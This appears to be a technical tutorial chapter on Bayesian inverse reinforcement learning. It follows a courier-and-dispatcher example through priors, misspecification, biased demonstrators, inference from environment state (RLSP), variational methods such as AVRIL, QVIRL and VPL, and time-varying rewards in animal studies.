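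The spread of the scores determines how extreme the weights are. With two objectives and independent Gaussian scores centred on zero, a standard deviation of 0.25 puts w between one third and two thirds 95 per cent of the time. A standard deviation of 3 gives a 60 per cent chance that one objective has more than 0.9 of the weight. When the standard deviation exceeds 1, the density has two peaks instead of a single peak at equal weights, and they move outwards as the spread grows. A wide Gaussian therefore assumes that most people care almost entirely about one objective, even if the designer chose it in order to assume little.

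Data on other people can replace some of this guesswork. Suppose earlier couriers had weights on speed that averaged 0.25 with a variance of 0.0375. A Dirichlet weight with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(s + 1), where s is the sum of the parameters, so s must be 4 and the parameters are 1 for speed and 3 for safety. In practice, the earlier weights are estimates. Their errors inflate the variance, and each estimate already reflects the prior used to produce it. A hierarchical model deals with both problems by fitting the population's parameters and everybody's weights together.

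A population prior helps most with a newcomer, but it can also have a lasting effect. If a new courier always takes B, the dispatcher's posterior eventually becomes her prior restricted to the range 0.36 to 0.67. The average w is then 0.515 under the flat prior and 0.485 under the population prior. These averages are close but fall on opposite sides of 0.5, so when B closes, the dispatcher sends the robot along A if she started with the flat prior and along C if she started with the population prior.

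### When the choice model is wrong

All of these posteriors rely on the Boltzmann formula. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from it are harmless when data are unlimited. An observer who only needs a reward with the right optimal policies can use the formula for any demonstrator that takes the best action in each state most often and gives every action some chance of being taken. The assumption of perfect optimality, by contrast, tolerates no error.

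Ranking all the policies correctly requires a more accurate model than identifying the best one. The Boltzmann model can have the wrong β, but must otherwise be correct. Suppose a courier with w = 0.8 follows the nine-in-ten rule, taking A on 90 per cent of mornings and B and C on 5 per cent each. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model and has no prior knowledge of the scores would correctly conclude that A is best, but wrongly conclude that B and C are equally good, when B is worth 6.8 to this courier and C is worth 2.

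Fixing β at a wrong value distorts the inferred preference weights, because they must sum to one and so cannot all grow or shrink to compensate. In ordinary IRL a wrong β is harmless because the inferred reward can be rescaled. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity between β and the scale of the reward in games, where a careful player with little at stake behaves just like a careless player with a lot at stake.

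For example, suppose the courier has w = 0.8 and β = 1, and the dispatcher has plenty of data. The best-fitting weight is 0.73 if she assumes β = 2 and 0.95 if she assumes β = 0.5. Route A is best at all three weights, but the implied trade-offs are very different. The courier would exchange one point of speed for 4 points of safety, but the dispatcher would estimate 2.7 points with β = 2 and 19 with β = 0.5.

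Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true rewards rank all policies identically. They proved that if an observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, no bound below 0.5 on this error can hold. At an error of 0.5, the two rewards are nearly unrelated. They also showed that for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, nearly opposite rewards can produce almost the same policy, so small errors in the observed policy can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

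The proof for the discount factor uses potential shaping, the kind of reward that cancels out over a trip, but only at one discount factor. An observer who assumes a slightly different discount factor may infer a reward containing an enormous shaping term. Behaviour cannot reveal this term, but it dominates the ranking once the discount factor changes. Known objectives and bounded weights leave much less room for such a term. A small error in the discount factor changes each route's return vector slightly, and the range of weights that explains B usually changes only slightly too. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among the candidates.

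Mistakes about the available options can be more serious for the dispatcher. Suppose route A was closed on the morning she saw the courier take B, and she didn't know. From an even prior with β = 1, she gives w = 0.8 a probability of 22 per cent. If she had known the courier was choosing only between B and C, she would have given it 51 per cent and thought it the most likely of the three. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

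### Biases that look like preferences

Random mistakes average out over many observations, but a consistent bias does not. Suppose a courier with w = 0.8 is so used to B that it feels two points better than it is. The courier takes B on 69 per cent of mornings and A on most of the others. A dispatcher who assumes β = 1 and no bias will settle on w = 0.61 and conclude that B is the courier's best route, and observing a thousand more mornings would only make her more certain.

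*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of a language model's answers. A rater's state can bias their judgements of certain prompts in one direction, and raters who work under the same conditions can share that bias. A reward model fitted to their comparisons is then likely to learn the bias as if it were a preference, and there is evidence from supervised learning that larger datasets do not reliably prevent such biases from growing.

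One response is to let β vary between comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower β for comparisons that are likely to be unreliable, so that they count for less. Lowering β equally for every comparison would mostly just rescale the reward. The method also needs some way to identify the unreliable comparisons. The dispatcher could discount choices made at the end of a long shift, but she would have to suspect beforehand that tiredness changes them.

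Behaviour alone may not show whether a user is biased. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. The user sometimes mistakes a success for a failure or the reverse, and updates rationally on what they perceive. Suppose they register 90 per cent of successes correctly but mistake 30 per cent of failures for successes. Options that succeed 80 and 50 per cent of the time then seem to succeed 78 and 60 per cent of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options really have those rates, so an observer who sees only the choices has to guess which of the two they are watching. An observer who knows the true rates can do better, and the dispatcher is in that position as long as her scores are right.

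Confirmation bias differs because the distortion depends on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues prove that a user who tends to overlook failures of a favoured option can stay with an inferior one for ever. An observer can expose this bias by making the favoured option fail several times in a row, because a biased user will keep choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. This test requires the observer to interfere with what the user receives. It is an open question whether watching alone could reveal the bias.

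People who are still learning break the assumption of a fixed policy. A new courier may take C in the first week to see what it is like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer during this period. If the observer knows only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero, copying the learner's latest action is enough to find good actions, but no method can be sure of recovering how much better one action is than another. If the learner chooses in a Boltzmann-rational way from estimates that converge on the truth, the observer can recover those differences from how often the learner has taken each action.

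### Evidence left in the environment

An observer who missed the behaviour can sometimes use its traces. Suppose the dispatcher did not see which route the courier took, but the van came back muddy and only routes B and C cross an unpaved road. The probability of mud is then the probability of B plus that of C. At β = 1 this is nearly 1 for w = 0.2, 0.85 for w = 0.5 and 0.23 for w = 0.8, so an even prior over these three weights becomes 0.48, 0.41 and 0.11. If every route were muddy, the dispatcher would learn nothing about w from the mud.

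The mud is evidence because the courier's choice helped put it there, whereas a delivery robot's low battery need not reflect anyone's preferences.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built an algorithm on evidence of this kind, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). A robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for T steps, and it sees only the present state, s₀. Her reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of broken vases. The weights, θ, resemble preference weights but can be negative and need not sum to one. The probability of the present state is a sum over every history that could have led to it:

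p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ).

RLSP starts with a guess at θ and improves it step by step. For each possible history, it computes how IRL would adjust θ if the robot had watched that history. It then averages these adjustments, weighting each by the probability of its history given s₀ and the current θ, and updates θ accordingly. This produces a single best estimate. Shah and colleagues also give a version that samples from the posterior, but found it noisy and slow.

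The robot has to know how the environment behaves, including what would have happened without Alice. When the actions are observed, the probabilities of the resulting transitions are the same under every candidate reward, so they cancel out of the posterior, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) points out. They don't cancel in RLSP, because the histories in the sum contain different transitions.

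The tests used small grid worlds where the robot's instructions left something out. In one, the robot had to reach a door and a vase stood in the way. Since Alice had moved around the room without breaking the vase, RLSP inferred that she wanted it intact, and the robot went around it. In another, a toy train ran along a track. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, whereas a robot penalized for any change to the room immediately broke the train to keep it where it was. In a third, the robot had no instructions, saw two apples in a basket and began to pick more.

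RLSP did not always infer the right weights. In a room where one of two batteries was gone and the train was running, it inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the two preferences have almost the same effect on the room. The robot still behaved correctly and put the remaining battery in the train. In a room where Alice had never had reason to pass near the vase, the intact vase was little evidence of her wishes. RLSP gave the vase almost no weight, and the robot broke it. The robot avoided the vase once it stopped assuming it knew where Alice had started, since from some starting points she would have had to walk round the vase.

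The assumed length of the history, T, affects how strong a preference seems. An unbroken vase is better evidence of care after a hundred steps than after ten. But two apples in a hundred steps suggest that Alice hardly cares about apples. When Shah and colleagues set T too high, RLSP still tended to learn what the robot should avoid but became worse at learning what the robot should do.

Deep RLSP, a later version introduced in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), samples histories instead of summing over them, because the sum is feasible only in very small environments. It trains one network to predict the action that led to a state and another to predict the state before it. Running these backwards from s₀ produces plausible pasts. The algorithm then runs the current policy forwards from the start of each past, and changes the reward to favour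 features that are more common in the backward runs than in the forward ones. It also learns the features from general experience of the environment.

The results on simulated robots were mixed. From a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" running forwards, Deep RLSP learned a reward that led to an average score of 4,591, against 13,236 for an agent trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which rewarded the robot for being in states similar to the snapshot, scored 6,466. For running backwards, the simple method scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP scored 5,730. The snapshots included the speed of each joint, so a single snapshot already contained most of the information about how to run. Simulating the past helped more with balancing on the front leg, where Deep RLSP came fairly close to the original skill and the simple method did not.

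This kind of evidence is well suited to household robots. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) introduces the PARSEC benchmark, in which a robot must put new objects away in a partly arranged home, using the existing arrangement and earlier observations of the user tidying up. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) describes such preferences through four constructs (spatial, habitual, semantic and commonsense) and turns each into a cost that a planner can trade off against the others.

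The state of a home can also mislead the robot. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess reveals little about how clean he would like it to be. Their method also assumes that one person produced the state, while most homes reflect compromises between several people. RLSP would also miss conditions that people value but did nothing to bring about, such as Shah and colleagues' example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

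## Variational inference: approximating a belief that cannot be computed

If the dispatcher has only a few preference weights to infer, she can compute her posterior by trying every candidate. That approach fails when the reward of every state is unknown. An eight-by-eight grid with ten possible rewards per square has 10⁶⁴ candidate reward functions, and rescaling the posterior requires the likelihood of every one.

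Computing each of those likelihoods also requires solving a separate planning problem, which is what slows PolicyWalk, the sampler from the previous section. Chan and van der Schaar add that the proven bound on how long PolicyWalk must run grows with the square of the number of states and does not hold when there are infinitely many states.

Variational inference searches for an approximation to the posterior instead of calculating it exactly. A designer picks a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and an algorithm looks for the member closest to the posterior.

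### The evidence lower bound

Let D be the observed behaviour and q(w) the simple distribution. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log q − log p over values drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Bayes' rule gives log p(w|D) = log p(D|w) + log p(w) − log p(D). Substituting this into the divergence between q and the posterior, and rearranging, gives

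log p(D) = E[log p(D|w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ posterior),

where E is an average over q. The left side does not depend on q. The last term contains the unknown posterior, but it can't be negative, so the other two terms on the right never add up to more than log p(D). Those two terms are the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the last term by the same amount, so an algorithm can move towards the posterior without computing it.

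The courier's single trip by B illustrates the bound. The table uses the even prior over three weights and β = 1 from the previous section.

| Belief about w = 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Expected log-likelihood | Divergence from prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior (a third each) | −1.26 | 0 | −1.26 |
| Certainty that w = 0.5 | −0.37 | 1.10 | −1.47 |
| The posterior (0.13, 0.65, 0.22) | −0.82 | 0.22 | −1.04 |

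A fully certain belief fits the evidence best but scores worst because it is so far from the prior. The exact posterior achieves the highest possible score, log p(D) = −1.04. When the exact posterior is this easy to compute, expectation-maximization can alternate between computing it and improving the rest of the model, without a variational approximation.

When the family is too simple to match the posterior, the direction of the divergence affects which approximation is chosen. The divergence is averaged over q, so it heavily penalizes putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only mildly penalizes missing part of the posterior. A single Gaussian fitted to a posterior with two separate peaks will therefore usually cover only one of them. Gui and Doshi (2023), in *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a different bound, based on whether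 each observed action was optimal, and count this tendency as an advantage when demonstrations are noisy. But it is a problem for a dispatcher who wants to know how uncertain to be, because the approximation tends to be narrower than the true posterior.

The spread of q can also mean different things. Chan and van der Schaar assume the courier has one fixed reward, so the spread represents the observer's uncertainty about it. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) uses an ELBO for rewards that are random, so that crossing the same bridge is worth more on some days than on others. More data should reduce the observer's uncertainty but not the day-to-day variation.

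### Gradients and encoders

An algorithm usually improves q by small steps, and at each step it needs to know how the ELBO would respond to a slightly different mean or spread. The expected log-likelihood is an average over random draws, and a draw alone does not reveal how it would have changed with the mean. The reparameterization trick solves this by writing each draw as

z = μ + σε,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of q, and ε is noise from a fixed standard Gaussian. For the courier, a score z can be turned into a weight on speed with w = 1/(1 + e^−z). If μ = 0.4, σ = 0.5 and the noise happens to be 1, then z = 0.9 and w = 0.71. With the same noise, raising μ to 0.5 gives w = 0.73. The algorithm can follow that change through to the likelihood of the courier's choice and adjust μ accordingly.

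This search still has to start afresh for every new courier. Amortization does most of the computation in advance by training a neural network, the encoder, to read a history and output μ and σ directly. After training on many histories, the encoder needs only one pass for each new one. But because it uses the same network parameters for every courier, its result for a particular courier may be worse than a dedicated search would find. The DWPI network, described earlier, also learns a map from behaviour to weights, but it returns a single answer instead of a distribution.

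### AVRIL: two networks and a soft constraint

Chan and van der Schaar built Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL) to remove the repeated planning. Its encoder takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs the mean and variance of the reward for that input. AVRIL amortizes inference across states rather than demonstrators, so each new demonstrator requires new training.

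The encoder alone can't produce a likelihood, because the Boltzmann formula needs Q-values, the expected returns from each action. AVRIL therefore trains a second network to estimate the Q-values directly. Any set of Q-values implies a reward for each observed step, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), which is the value of the action minus the discounted value of the next one. AVRIL requires this implied reward to be reasonably probable under the encoder's distribution. Each observed step contributes

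log P(a|s) − KL(q(r) ‖ prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

to the objective. The opening term is the log of the Boltzmann probability and scores how well the Q-network predicts the action. The last is a soft version of the Bellman equation, the rule that connects the value of one step with the value of the next, and λ sets its strength. A single training run improves both networks together. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that this is faster than sampling by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples.

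"Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested AVRIL on intensive-care records, using it to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and whether they would also give antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision of the methods compared. The inferred reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. But nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so these results can't show whether AVRIL's uncertainty about it was well calibrated.

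*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. Each type of evidence has its own likelihood, and the method sums the log-likelihoods, so designers don't have to decide how much weight to give a rating relative to a demonstration. The training objective still contains hand-set coefficients for the KL term and AVRIL's constraint.

### QVIRL: infer the values first

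Getting from a reward to its optimal Q-values takes planning, but the reverse takes one subtraction. The inverse Bellman equation is

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. If turning onto the bridge is worth 8 in total, the best turn on the far side is worth 6, and γ = 0.9, then the bridge itself must be worth 8 − 5.4 = 2.6. In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues used this asymmetry in Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which maintains a distribution over optimal Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it.

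The encoder outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers for each state and action. Comparing these lists gives the correlation between any two Q-values. Correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so behaviour reveals the differences between Q-values much better than their levels. The Q-values of two turns might each have a standard deviation of 5, but if their correlation is 0.98, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 1.

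The Bellman equation takes a maximum over Q-values, but the larger of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL therefore uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. It computes the exact mean and variance of the larger of two Q-values, treats that maximum as Gaussian, and repeats the calculation with each remaining action's Q-value. Suppose the far side of the bridge has two turns, each worth 6 on average with an independent standard deviation of 1. Clark's formulas give their maximum a mean of 6.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83, because the better turn is probably worth more than 6. The bridge's own reward is then about 2.1. A simpler version of QVIRL, which uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean, would value the far side at 6 and overestimate the bridge's reward at 2.6.

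QVIRL must also predict actions from uncertain Q-values. It divides each difference between two Q-values by a number that grows with the uncertainty about that difference, then applies the Boltzmann formula. If one turn is worth 2 points more than another and β = 1, an observer who is sure of that difference expects the courier to take the better turn 88 per cent of the time. If the observer's estimate of the difference has a standard deviation of 2, the figure drops to 79 per cent.

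Training maximizes the log of these averaged probabilities minus the divergence between the inferred rewards and their prior. This objective is close to the ELBO, which averages the logs instead. For large environments, Bajgar and colleagues also multiply the divergence by a coefficient that the designer has to choose.

### A test against the true posterior

The main test used 100 random eight-by-eight grids. Each square had a reward from a Gaussian prior with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. A simulated demonstrator with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps, so at least 39 of the 64 squares went unvisited. Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL with 5,000 samples from ValueWalk, a slow sampler that draws from the true posterior.

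They checked calibration by measuring how often the true reward fell inside the 90 per cent credible interval, the range to which a method assigns 90 per cent probability. For a calibrated method, this should happen 90 per cent of the time. They also measured the Wasserstein distance from the reference, which is how far, on average, one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

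| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance from the reference posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |

AVRIL did this badly even though Bajgar and colleagues gave it the environment's dynamics, which the original version lacks, and used ten separate grids to choose the λ that brought it closest to the reference.

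Coverage of 90 per cent is weak evidence that QVIRL learned from the demonstrations, because the rewards came from the same prior that QVIRL starts with. An observer who ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also achieve 90 per cent coverage. The prior would score about −2.52 on log density, and even the exact posterior improved on this only slightly, as expected from 25 steps. The distance from the reference is therefore better evidence that QVIRL learned what it could from the demonstrations.

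The methods differ more clearly in the policies they produce. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100, a policy based on QVIRL's average reward scored 70.8, one based on ValueWalk's scored 75.4, and one based on AVRIL's scored −22.2.

A posterior also allows a cautious policy, which maximizes the average return over the worst 10 per cent of plausible rewards. Using this policy raised AVRIL's true return to 36.7 and lowered QVIRL's to 66.9. Under the reference posterior, QVIRL's worst-case average rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, while its expected return fell from 106.4 to 89.6. ValueWalk's worst-case average rose slightly more, from 59.9 to 62.1, and its expected return fell less. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL probably approximates the extremes of the posterior less well than its average.

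The uncertainty was more useful for choosing what to observe next. When the methods could pick the starting square of each new demonstration, QVIRL learned nearly as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests.

On two Atari games, QVIRL learned from 20 demonstrations and raw screen images. The table includes IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that estimates Q-values but not their uncertainty, and behaviour cloning, which learns to predict the demonstrator's actions.

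| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

QVIRL assigned much higher probability than the other methods to actions in demonstrations it had not seen. Some of that advantage comes from averaging over uncertain Q-values, which makes predictions less extreme and so reduces the penalty for wrong ones. No sampler can supply a reference posterior at this scale, so the Atari results don't test calibration. The prior also took considerable work to build, because it combined several hand-chosen measures of how similar two screens are, with different settings for each game.

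### Why AVRIL's uncertainty fails

AVRIL's trouble follows from its objective. Suppose the reward implied by the Q-network lies exactly at the encoder's mean. The density of a Gaussian at its mean rises without limit as the Gaussian narrows, so the constraint term always favours a narrower distribution. The KL term resists. If the two terms appear equally often, the best variance is

σ² = (1 − λ) × prior variance.

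When λ is close to 0, the posterior has the same spread as the prior, and when λ reaches 1, it collapses to a point. The variance is larger if the implied rewards disagree with the mean, but the formula doesn't include the amount of evidence, so a dispatcher who doubled the number of similar demonstrations would get the same spread.

Bajgar and colleagues saw both failures on a three-by-three grid, where the prior had a standard deviation of 66. At λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. At λ = 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine squares, instead of the correct 40 to 64. At λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight squares. The collapse happened well below λ = 1, perhaps because several actions share the reward of one square, so several constraint terms apply to it.

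A separate cause is that AVRIL has only one estimate of the Q-values. Many rewards fit the demonstrations, but they imply different optimal policies, and an encoder tied to a single set of Q-values can't represent that variety. The KL term also distorts the means by pulling rewards towards zero. The Q-network can often adjust to match without predicting actions any worse, because actions depend only on differences between Q-values.

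In their own small grid, Chan and van der Schaar had found that AVRIL was most uncertain about the states the demonstrator had not visited. This is encouraging, but the original method updates rewards only for states in the demonstrations, so it would show the same pattern even if its uncertainty about visited states were badly wrong.

### Encoders trained across many people

AVRIL and QVIRL infer preferences from one demonstrator at a time. An encoder trained on data from many people can instead estimate a new person's preferences quickly, much as a population prior helped the dispatcher with a new courier. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to people's judgements of text and robot behaviour.

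Variational Preference Learning (VPL) learns from labelled comparisons, so it needs more than interaction alone. Its encoder takes several comparisons by one person and outputs a Gaussian over a short vector z. A reward model then scores any option given z, and the two-option Boltzmann formula converts the scores into the probability of each answer. Training maximizes an ELBO over many people. The reward model uses z in place of preference weights, but the entries of z don't correspond to named objectives, so they don't directly show how much a person values safety.

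Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users. In one dataset, two users agreed on the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about the middle two. Poddar and colleagues built two other datasets from an existing collection of rated chatbot answers, with each user judging by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. They removed the pairs on which every user agreed.

| Users | One reward model for everyone | VPL |
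|---|---|---|
| Two pet owners, where they disagree | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two judges of chatbot answers | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four judges of chatbot answers | 53.5% | 61.5% |

These figures are the share of preferences predicted correctly with GPT-2, a small language model. The comparison favors VPL, because a single reward model cannot match both users' preferences when they disagree on every remaining pair. Still, it shows that a handful of answers can be enough to identify which kind of user gave them. VPL kept its advantage when a quarter of those answers were reversed at random. When half were reversed, the answers carried no information, and VPL did no better than the single model.

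VPL's learned rewards also differed greatly in scale from one z to another, because comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward. This made it hard to train one policy for all users, so Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to the others in the data. This average always lies between 0 and 1.

The encoder can also fail without any obvious sign. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL's encoder often gave users with different tastes nearly the same z. The paper calls this posterior collapse, a familiar problem in other models with an encoder. The reward model receives the full text of both answers and may learn to predict most choices without z. If it does not use z, the ELBO is highest when the encoder returns the prior for every user,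 because the divergence term is then zero.

Kim and Kim propose a simple check, which is to reverse every answer a user gave and run the encoder again. With one language model, the mean of z changed sign and the variance stayed the same, as one would hope for a user with opposite tastes. With a larger one, both stayed the same, even on the simple pets data. Their remedy adds a training penalty when reversed answers don't reverse the mean, and it also changes the encoder and the reward model. They report that the remedy reduces collapse and improves predictions.

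### Learning from example responses

*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentPersonal, a method that uses example responses instead of comparisons between two options. It receives between one and sixteen prompts from a user, each with a response suited to that user. A frozen language model converts each pair into a vector, and a small network maps the average vector to the mean and standard deviation of 16 numbers. A draw from that distribution scales 16 shared adjustments to the language model. Training rewards the adjusted model for predicting other responses meant for the same user. This is closer than VPL to learning from demonstrations, but the examples are responses that suit the user rather than the user's own behaviour.

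Chen and colleagues tested LatentPersonal on people it had not seen in training. With one example on HiCUPID, a benchmark for personal assistants, it had a word-overlap score of 0.416, against 0.402 for the best alternative. A language model also judged how personal the content was, and gave it 5.95 out of 10, against 5.64. Both margins are smaller than the reported uncertainties. With eight examples, LatentPersonal no longer led on the judge's score, with 6.24 against 6.26 for ordinary fine-tuning. Using another person's vector made the responses worse, so the inferred vectors carry information about individuals. Removing the KL term cut the one-example overlap score to 0.268.

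These tests measure only the quality of responses, so they don't show whether the inferred spread is right. One reason to doubt the spread is that ten identical examples have the same average as one, so the encoder must give them the same spread, whereas a Bayesian observer who treated them as separate evidence would become more confident.

Chen and colleagues also multiply the divergence by 0.01. If the rest of the objective is a full log-likelihood, multiplying the divergence by c has the same effect on the best q as counting all the evidence 1/c times. For the dispatcher, a coefficient of 0.1 would make one trip by B count as ten and raise her belief in w = 0.5 from 65 to over 99.9 per cent. Such a coefficient can improve predictions, but the resulting distribution is no longer the posterior for the stated prior and likelihood.

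### Calibration with simulated demonstrators

QVIRL's good calibration shows that it approximates the posterior implied by its assumptions well. Those assumptions held in the grid test, where the demonstrators followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, QVIRL used their true β and the prior that had generated the rewards, and it was given the outcome of every action. ValueWalk makes the same assumptions, so if they are false for a real person, both methods can be wrong in the same way, and closer agreement between them will not correct the error.

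For example, the courier with w = 0.8 has a habit that makes B feel two points better. After 100 mornings, a dispatcher who doesn't know about the habit gets a 90 per cent interval of about 0.58 to 0.64, far below the true weight, even if she computes the posterior exactly.

Bajgar and colleagues tested one false assumption by giving QVIRL the wrong β, the demonstrator's assumed consistency, on grids with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With little data, QVIRL predicted the best action more accurately when it assumed a less consistent demonstrator than the real one. They advise erring slightly towards assuming less consistency. They tested only predictions, not how often the credible intervals still contained the true reward.

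Calibration of weights is hard to check on real people because nobody knows their true weights, and Dynamic Preference Inference, which also maximizes an ELBO, has no true weights to check against. An observer can still compare predicted choices with later ones. The dispatcher's fitted model predicts that the courier will take B on 60 per cent of mornings and C on 4 per cent. The courier actually takes B on 69 per cent and almost never takes C, so the dispatcher could detect the mistake after several hundred mornings. But if roadworks close C, the courier chooses between A and B with exactly the same probabilities as an unbiased courier with w = 0.58, and the dispatcher can no longer detect the habit. Her predictions will be perfectly calibrated even though her estimate of the weight is still wrong.

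## Weights that change while they are observed

An agent's preference weights can change during observation. A deadline makes people hurry, a near miss makes them careful, and a thirsty animal loses interest in water after drinking. The dispatcher has so far assumed that the courier's weight on speed stays the same. Suppose it falls from 0.8 to 0.2 halfway through a month. If she pools all the trips, she will estimate a weight of about 0.5, which the courier never had. She will also expect B on most mornings, although the courier took it on fewer than one in five.

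### Noise, circumstances or a new preference

Suppose the courier has taken A for weeks and takes B this morning. The switch may be a lapse, since at β = 1 a courier with w = 0.8 still takes B on 23 per cent of mornings. The roads may also have changed. A courier with w = 0.7 prefers A by 0.3 points in dry weather, but if rain lowers A's speed score from 10 to 9, the same courier prefers B by 0.4. Or the weight itself may have fallen below 2/3.

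More observations would normally settle the question, but old observations may no longer apply. The past week gives the dispatcher very few trips, while the past year may mix several different weights. If she let the weight take any value each morning, she could explain every possible sequence of routes without assuming any lapses, but she would have no basis for predicting tomorrow's route.

The ambiguity of ordinary IRL also recurs at every step. Earlier, a fixed reward could be recovered only up to an arbitrary value function, with one free number per state. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from the version for changing rewards:

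rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γ E[νₜ₊₁(s′)].

The function ν can now differ at every step. On a grid of 25 squares watched for 50 steps, the observer has to estimate 1,250 numbers instead of 25, and can make progress only by assuming something about how preferences change.

### Smooth drift

Dynamic IRL assumes that they change gradually. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which gives every state a fixed reward:

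rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s), with αₖ,ₜ = αₖ,ₜ₋₁ + ε.

Here uₖ is the k-th map, αₖ,ₜ is its weight at time t, and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A small σ makes the weights drift slowly.

The method alternates between two updates. It first holds the weights fixed and finds the maps that make the observed moves most probable, with a penalty on large values. Then it holds the maps fixed and finds the best weights, with a penalty of (αₖ,ₜ − αₖ,ₜ₋₁)²/2σ² for each change. This produces one best path for each weight.

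The main test used records of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. Ten water-deprived mice roamed it for seven hours, and a port at one end node supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. From 200 similar trips, Dynamic IRL recovered a "water" map and a "home" map. The port was the most rewarding place at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For another ten mice, which were not water-deprived and had no port, the maps were "home" and "explore". The "explore" map rewarded many places in the maze but not the entrance.

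These weights resemble preference weights, but they can be negative and need not sum to one. Their overall size also acts as β, so an observer who wants preference weights has to separate them from β.

A stronger assumption is that every trip follows the same time course, so that all the mice have the same weights six seconds in. Ashwood and colleagues therefore first had to select similar trips with a clustering algorithm. They report that the method needs over a hundred trips, because a single decision may give no information about which map is active. Pooling can also make the weights appear to change more smoothly than they do in any animal. If each mouse turns for home abruptly, but at a different moment, the shared weight on home will rise gradually.

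*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers time-varying weights on features of states and actions. It first fits weights that describe behaviour, then subtracts the part due to expected future value. The subtraction is tractable only when the states are discrete, so the recovered rewards could be checked only in discrete settings.

### Sudden switches

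Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that an animal switches between a few modes, each with its own reward function. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, models the switching as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next mode depends only on the current one.

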